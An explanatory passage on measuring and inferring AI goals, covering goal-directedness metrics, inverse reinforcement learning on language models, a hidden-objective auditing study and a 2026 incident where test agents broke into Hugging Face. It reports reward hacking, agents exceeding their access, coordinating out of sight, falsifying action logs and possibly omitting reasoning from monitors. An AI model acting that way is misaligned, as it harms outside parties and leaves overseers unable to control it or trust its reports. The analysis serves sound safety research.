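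They also tested whether Taxi policies satisfy Wentworth's condition for an agent that receives no intermediate reward, and found that the program's values moved further from it during training. This is expected because a fully trained program's values differ from that condition by the size of the immediate reward, and every step in Taxi gives a reward.

### A language model

No one can list the reward functions for a language model or solve for the best policy, so Xu and Rivera replaced sparse rewards with sparse training. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on mathematical word problems. The dense version trained the model to predict every token (a word or part of a word) in a solution, while the sparse versions trained it on only one or ten randomly chosen tokens.

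Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on the models' internal activations and applied it to models fine-tuned on a second collection of problems. The classifier ranked the models correctly, with one-token training as the sparsest, then ten-token training, then dense training. It was over 70 per cent accurate on the dense models. It also labelled models trained on people's preferences between whole answers as sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy, though Xu and Rivera call that result tentative.

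This is good evidence that the amount of correction has a detectable effect that carries over between two sets of maths problems, but it is weak evidence about goals. A model that gets feedback on one random token is still learning to predict tokens and isn't rewarded for reaching an outcome. It also gets much less information from each solution, so the classifier may have detected only how far the fine-tuning had changed the model. Xu and Rivera acknowledge that their classifiers may be detecting quirks of the fine-tuning, and they didn't test whether the result carries over to a different model.

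### Agents and devices

Random actions are a poor model of things that lack goals, because a stone, a thermostat and the clockwork toy all behave regularly. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares goals with a better alternative, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it by its beliefs and desires. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way. For the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than the enormous list of numbers that makes up the network.

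Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if one describes it directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs, and an agent if one describes it by what it optimises. With equal prior odds,

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the recorded actions averaged over possible goals, and M_d is the same average over possible devices. This is the classifier's p with devices in place of random policies.

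Their demonstration uses a grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal worth 1 on arrival. An agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise. Averaging over all values of ε, when exactly one of the four moves is best at every step, gives a record of T steps with m mistakes the probability

(1/3)^m / [(T + 1) × C(T, m)],

where C(T, m) is the number of ways to choose which m steps are the mistakes. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell in front of it. There are 24 such situations, and any probabilities for the four moves are possible in each. If a device meets one situation n times and always makes the same move, the average over those probabilities is 6/[(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)].

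Suppose an object rolls ten steps to the right through empty cells towards a balloon, and the other three balloons are behind it. The agent average is 1/4 × 1/11, or about 0.023, plus a negligible amount from the other goals. The device average is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or about 0.0035. The probability that the object is an agent is therefore 87 per cent, even if it is actually a clockwork toy. If it then rolls past the balloon and continues for ten more steps, its path includes at least ten mistakes under every goal, and the probability that it is an agent drops below one in a million.

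The result depends heavily on the priors. With 400 possible goals instead of four, and still only one that fits, the first ten steps would give a 6 per cent probability that the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues also allow the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), so a system that visits one balloon and then another can still count as an agent. This makes the test more realistic, but it also means that more records look like the behaviour of agents.

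For a general version, Orseau and colleagues consider giving less weight to devices and reward functions with longer descriptions. But for the same reason as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about planners, describing an agent as a device then adds at most a constant to the length of the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well. Agents' planning is not penalised, however, so everything may then start to look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose counting the length of an agent's reward function twice. They present this as an example of a correction, and the behaviour could not show that two is the right number.

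### Simple goals that are hard to pursue

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, measures the gap between how simple a goal is and how complicated it is to pursue. Xu and Rivera restate her definition in roughly this form:

g(π) = the largest value, over all utility functions u, of [ min K(π') − K(u) ],

where K is again Kolmogorov complexity, and the minimum is over all policies π' that do at least as well as π according to u. A policy has a high g if some simply described goal exists that only complicated policies achieve as well. Paying an agent for its own habit doesn't help, because the reward function is then about as complicated as the habit and the difference is close to zero. Doing badly doesn't help either, because a simple policy would do just as well.

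Description length works in cases where sparsity doesn't. For example, corridor reward function (c), whose reward is the state's number, isn't sparse but has a very short description. But sparsity is easier to compute, because finding g would mean searching through every utility function, and no program can compute K in general. Xu and Rivera present their randomly drawn sparse rewards as a practical substitute.

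The definition has a problem with agents that plan. "Do whatever is best for u" is itself a description of a policy, only slightly longer than u, so g can never be large in an environment that a program can solve. Kosoy therefore counts computing time and memory in the complexity as well. The rules for winning at chess fit on a page, but playing well takes a lot of computation, so a strong chess program would get a high g. She later found that length alone can work if the agent has to allow for every environment that a computer could simulate, because then no program can compute the best policy. Her full definition also subtracts the complexity of the agent's beliefs, which prevents an observer from explaining a habit by an elaborate false belief.

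Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant. This is an advantage over the score G, which went from 0 to 3/2 in the two-state world. But someone still has to choose how much weight to give computing time relative to program length, and that constant matters for an agent as simple as the one in the corridor.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a utility function helps to predict what a system does. They use soft-optimal policies as their model of an agent, with β in place of 1/λ, so a higher β means fewer mistakes. For an MDP, the maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) of π towards a utility function U is

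MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k)) ],

where π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U, k is the number of actions, and the sum runs over the decisions that the system makes. The second term is the accuracy of guessing at random, so the measure is zero when U is of no use.

In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the model with the best-fitting β gives that move a probability of 80 per cent, and the average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

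The best β adjusts to the size of the rewards, so doubling U does not change the MEG. If nothing the system does can affect U, the MEG is zero. If the system's goal is unknown, its MEG is the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all functions of the state that a certain neural network can represent.

The result then depends on the class of utility functions. In the two-state world, suppose the utility functions reward arrival in a state and the agent is equally likely to start in A or B. An agent that always swaps gets 0. This is because a soft-optimal agent that prefers B goes there from both states, so predicting the moves from A to B better means predicting the moves back worse, and the loss outweighs the gain. If we also allow utility functions on transitions, a reward for moving predicts every swap, and the agent gets the maximum of 0.69 per decision. MacDermott and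 colleagues point out that with a rich enough class, every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would tell us little.

"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), on a windy grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The table gives the MEG for the grid's own rewards and for a neural network fitted to the agent's behaviour.

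| Policy | Grid's own rewards | Fitted utility function |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal region 2 squares long | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal region 3 squares long | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal region 4 squares long | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10 per cent random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50 per cent random actions | 0.2 | 2.9 |

MacDermott and colleagues attribute the fall in the first column to the task becoming easier. As the goal region grows, more policies do well, so doing well is less impressive (though the score rises slightly from 3 squares to 4). The score for the fitted utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest squares in the region, and a narrower goal explains that better. An observer who took the fitted function literally would conclude that the agent's goal is to reach only the nearest squares, when the others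 would serve equally well.

The fitted score in the first row should be at least as high as the known one, since the network can represent the grid's own rewards. It is lower because the fitting can stop before it finds the best function, so the second column contains lower bounds. The score drops from 37.8 to 2.4 for an agent that still acts optimally nine times out of ten, probably because its random actions sometimes take it over the cliff. A soft-optimal agent almost never makes a mistake that bad unless β is low, and a low β predicts the other moves badly. The measure therefore gives lower scores to agents whose mistakes don't follow the assumed pattern.

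MEG can't distinguish a system's goal from the means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, its goal-directedness towards those variables is at least as high as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that cares about the state of the world next week will look at least as goal-directed towards its state tomorrow. This makes it easier to detect that a system has some goal, because the observer needn't watch for long, but harder to find out which one.

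The measure also covers only the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ in a single early action may reach different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment could separate real goals from accidental ones, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), a later critique, argues that the behavioural definition is too permissive. Without qualification, any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence, so a stone could count as craving cheese. MEG avoids the simple version of this problem because it is zero for outcomes a system can't affect. The critique partly concedes this, but replies that the example can be altered, and that the answer then depends on what counts as affecting the outcome. This objection is fair, because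 the observer decides which variables to include in the model and how they influence each other.

A goal-directed system can also perform poorly because it lacks the ability to achieve its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities. A model that measures blocks badly but builds the best tower it can would get the full score for goal-directedness. A system may also pursue its goal sensibly but have false beliefs about its environment. To account for this, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) judges an agent's behaviour against both its internal beliefs and the true state of its environment, which requires looking inside the agent.

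## Inferring the goals of current AI systems

Developers of language models now do much of their reinforcement learning with a very sparse reward. A model writes out its reasoning and an answer to a mathematical problem, or makes a series of changes to a program. A checker then compares the answer with the correct one, or runs tests on the program, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The transcript may run to thousands of tokens, all of which share the one reward at the end.

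### What a pass leaves open

A reward of 1 for passing a program's tests is a final-state reward, so every way of passing earns the same amount. Repairing the fault in the program earns 1, and so does a change that makes it print whatever the tests expect. Suppose that 95 out of 100 training tasks have tests that only a real repair can pass. The other 5 are impossible to solve properly, but a trick can pass their tests. A model that attempts only real repairs earns at most 95, while one that also uses tricks earns up to 100. Training slightly favours the tricks, but an observer who saw only the 95 ordinary tasks couldn't tell the two models apart.

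The goal a model acquires may differ from the reward even if the checker never makes a mistake. During training, the reward is a number that determines how much the algorithm strengthens or weakens the tendencies behind a transcript. The resulting network needn't represent the checker at all, just as the CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level. A model that always passes may be trying to solve the user's problem or to get a pass, or it may just be repeating methods that worked before. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) points out that training with verifiable rewards doesn't reveal which objective a model has internalised.

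An observer may want to know which reward function the developers used, or what goals the trained model now pursues. Answers about the reward function are much easier to check, and most applications of inverse reinforcement learning to language models have tried to infer that function.

### Recovering a known training reward

Many chatbots are also trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's judgements scores each answer. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover such a reward from a language model trained with it. So that they would know the true reward in advance, they replaced the human judgements with a program that rates how toxic a text is. They then rewarded two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, for low ratings.

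They then looked for a reward function of the form R(o) = w · h(o) + b, where o is a text and h(o) is the list of numbers the original language model uses to represent it. The method takes pairs of texts, one non-toxic and one toxic, and adjusts w to make the non-toxic one score higher. If x is the non-toxic text's score minus the toxic text's, the loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrong ranking raises the loss by twice as much as a correct ranking with the same margin lowers it.

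The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. Joselowitz and colleagues also used them to retrain the original models. The table shows the toxicity probability on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
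| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The results for the smaller model support the claim that the inferred reward can replace the true one, but those for the larger model add little support because the true reward had hardly changed its behaviour. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because the inferred rewards agreed with the labels slightly better than the program that supplied the true reward. Higher accuracy is good in a toxicity detector, but here it also means that the inferred rewards were not exact copies of the training reward, which would have reproduced the program's errors.

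The results also showed the ambiguity of IRL. Joselowitz and colleagues compared eight versions of the smaller model's inferred reward, out of 60 successive ones, that classified about equally well. Some gave large positive rewards to non-toxic text, and others gave large negative rewards to toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, since each version could reflect a different human preference, but all the versions came from the same training run on the same data. The loss also depends only on the difference between two scores, so b cancels out. Adding 10 to every reward can therefore turn a function that penalises toxic text into one that rewards non-toxic text without affecting the fit.

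The researchers also knew in advance that they were looking for toxicity. They took the training pairs from a collection of sentences already labelled for toxicity, so the method had little else to learn from. For a model whose training is secret, they recommend choosing prompts that capture the property of interest. But an auditor who doesn't already suspect the right property may choose prompts on which the model's goal doesn't affect its output.

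### A distribution over objectives

Bou and colleagues, from the same research group, return a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one. Their method treats each prompt and answer as a one-step decision. It compares an answer from the trained model with an answer from the untrained version, and assumes that the probability of preferring the trained model's answer is

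1 / (1 + exp(−αθ · Δφ)),

where Δφ is the difference between the two answers' features, θ holds the unknown reward weights and α is a fixed number that sets how consistent the preferences are. The prior is a bell curve around zero for every weight. The data arrive in rounds, and the posterior from one round becomes the prior for the next. If the distribution narrows from round to round, Bou and colleagues take this as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

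Bou and colleagues then check whether the distribution can be trusted. In one check, they insert irrelevant keywords. A sound reward function should become less certain about such inputs, whereas one that relies on the keywords becomes more confident. In another, they train the original model on the average inferred reward. They report that this reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did, and that the method also worked for a reward based on helpfulness.

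Reporting the uncertainty is a clear improvement, but a narrower distribution doesn't always mean less ambiguity. Bou and colleagues make the calculation manageable by approximating the posterior with one in which the weights are independent of each other. Suppose that insults and swearing always rise and fall together in the data. The pairs then determine the sum of the two weights but not how it is divided between them. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, its correct posterior variance cannot fall below 0.5, however many pairs are observed. Under the approximation, both variances shrink towards zero. The auditor would seem to know both weights and be overconfident about the first text that contained an insult without a swear word.

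A more basic limit of the retraining check is that many reward functions in a feasible set lead to the same behaviour, and any of them could pass. Bou and colleagues nonetheless treat success as strong evidence that they have recovered the model's true training objective. Even the exact training reward would only describe what shaped the model, which may not be what the model pursues.

### A planted goal

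Researchers can test methods for finding a model's acquired goal by deliberately training a model to have a particular goal. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit supposed errors in reward models, including a fictional preference for recipes containing chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

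Three teams found the objective using behavioural tests, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective. This suggests that evidence beyond behaviour can help a great deal, though four teams are too few to show which kind mattered most. The training data were also unusually revealing, because the researchers had taught the model about the errors using documents that described them. If a goal emerged by accident from pass-or-fail rewards, there might be no such documents to find.

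### Effort and mistaken beliefs

Other researchers give a model an explicit goal and ask how consistently it pursues that goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, eight models that were available in early 2025 worked with simulated blocks. The score for a task is

(actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result),

where the achievable result assumes full use of the model's abilities. For example, one task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10 per cent, so it paid to measure several times. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated how tall a tower it could build with errors of that size. If random towers average 15 cm, a model's skill would allow 17 cm and its real towers average 16 cm,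 its score is 0.5.

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Prompting the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

A model with a low score may be pursuing the goal half-heartedly, or it may be fully pursuing a slightly different goal, such as building a tall tower in as few steps as possible. An IRL method would represent the second case as a penalty for each measurement. To test which description is better, one could vary how much an extra measurement improves the tower and see whether a single fixed penalty predicts when the model stops measuring.

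The 2026 study *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* examined a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in text versions of grid mazes. Its moves were optimal 97 per cent of the time in 7 by 7 grids and 79 per cent of the time in 15 by 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to the layout of particular grids.

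A useless object did affect the model's moves. When the researchers put a key in a maze that had no door, the model collected the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short and a key lay on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time. An IRL method would probably assign the key a small positive reward, but the researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with goals because collecting keys is common in games. Both explanations fit these runs. Giving the key an unfamiliar name might remove the association with games, but it would not remove a reward for the object itself.

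To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small networks that predict facts about the maze from the model's activations. The best probe identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares. For most grid sizes, its estimates of the agent's and the goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. Depending on grid size, 42 to 74 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the map decoded from the model's activations. They conclude that many failures came from the model's inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

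This method separates beliefs from goals directly, which can't be done from behaviour alone. But the percentages need to be compared with a baseline. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so a wrong move will often be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded map also only approximates whatever the model uses. In the smallest grids, 90 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 97 per cent in the real grid.

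A probe can show that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link. One could look for it by altering the activations to indicate a different goal square and seeing whether the model goes there.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one specified weakness in a target program. Hundreds of the agents instead broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype.

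OpenAI first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later sent two of its staff to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation was scored.

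The strongest evidence is that the agents already had the answers days before the break-in. They had worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of setting up the message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, likewise said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had the answers and turned to the scoring system.

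The agents' reasoning explains why the answers weren't enough. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag and to disqualify any agent whose transcript showed the flag too early. Some warned newcomers not to look at the answer for their own task. An agent that only wanted answers would have no reason to avoid one, so this behaviour strongly supports METR's reading.

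As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Someone who knew this, and assumed that the agents knew it too, would wrongly conclude that they didn't care much about passing. An observer would make the same mistake by inferring that Alice dislikes a corridor when she only believes that its floor is unsafe. The agents' expectation of a check wasn't unreasonable. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one reader pointed out that the public version of ExploitGym penalises flags that an agent first sees by an unintended route.

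### Which goals still fit

Even if METR is right, the agents probably wanted to understand the scorer as a means to some other goal. Several such goals are still possible, and different agents may have had different ones.

| Possible goal | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing its own task | One agent cancelled an experiment on the scorer because it might spoil its own result | Other agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail |
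| Helping the other agents | Agents described such experiments as useful to their peers | Many volunteers had little left to lose |
| Doing what other agents asked | Many agents took on work that others assigned | Many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the message board |

The volunteers are weak evidence of concern for other agents, because many of them expected to lose little by helping. The agents that recruited them often chose ones that had almost used up their budget, or that expected disqualification because they had already seen their flag. Volunteering would be better evidence if it came from an agent with plenty of budget and a solvable task, since that agent would be giving up a likely pass.

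Obedience is also hard to rule out. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so the agents may have treated messages on the board as instructions. METR had no mandate to investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

The tasks also encouraged the agents to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the specified way. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by deceiving the scorer, as with the 5 impossible tasks in the earlier example. The incident therefore shows what these agents did when honest work couldn't succeed, and is weaker evidence of what they would have done with tasks they could solve.

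### How far to trust the stated reasoning

METR's interpretation depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they were working. This text is valuable because it can reveal the agents' beliefs, which can't be settled from their actions alone. But an agent can write down a reason that had little to do with its action, and can omit the actual reason.

Some evidence suggests that the agents weren't disguising their reasoning. They worked hard to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself. The evidence would be weaker for a model whose developers had penalised it for admitting to cheating while still rewarding it for passing, because, as a reader argued in the LessWrong discussion, its best strategy would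 be to cheat and leave that out of its reasoning.

The agents had created false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts of their actions. All the false entries METR found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

The investigators also couldn't read most of the material, so they relied on summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was summarising, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific sign that the model had misled it deliberately, but couldn't rule this out. Such errors would matter most for judgements about motive, because a sympathetic summary tends to repeat the agent's own account of why it acted.

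The evidence is strongest where reasoning and behaviour support each other, as with the agents who warned others away from the answers. An experiment could go further by running the same agents again and convincing them that the scorer would look only at the flag. Agents that wanted only to pass would submit their flags and stop, whereas agents that wanted to help their peers might first make sure that everyone else had a flag. METR couldn't run this test on the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.
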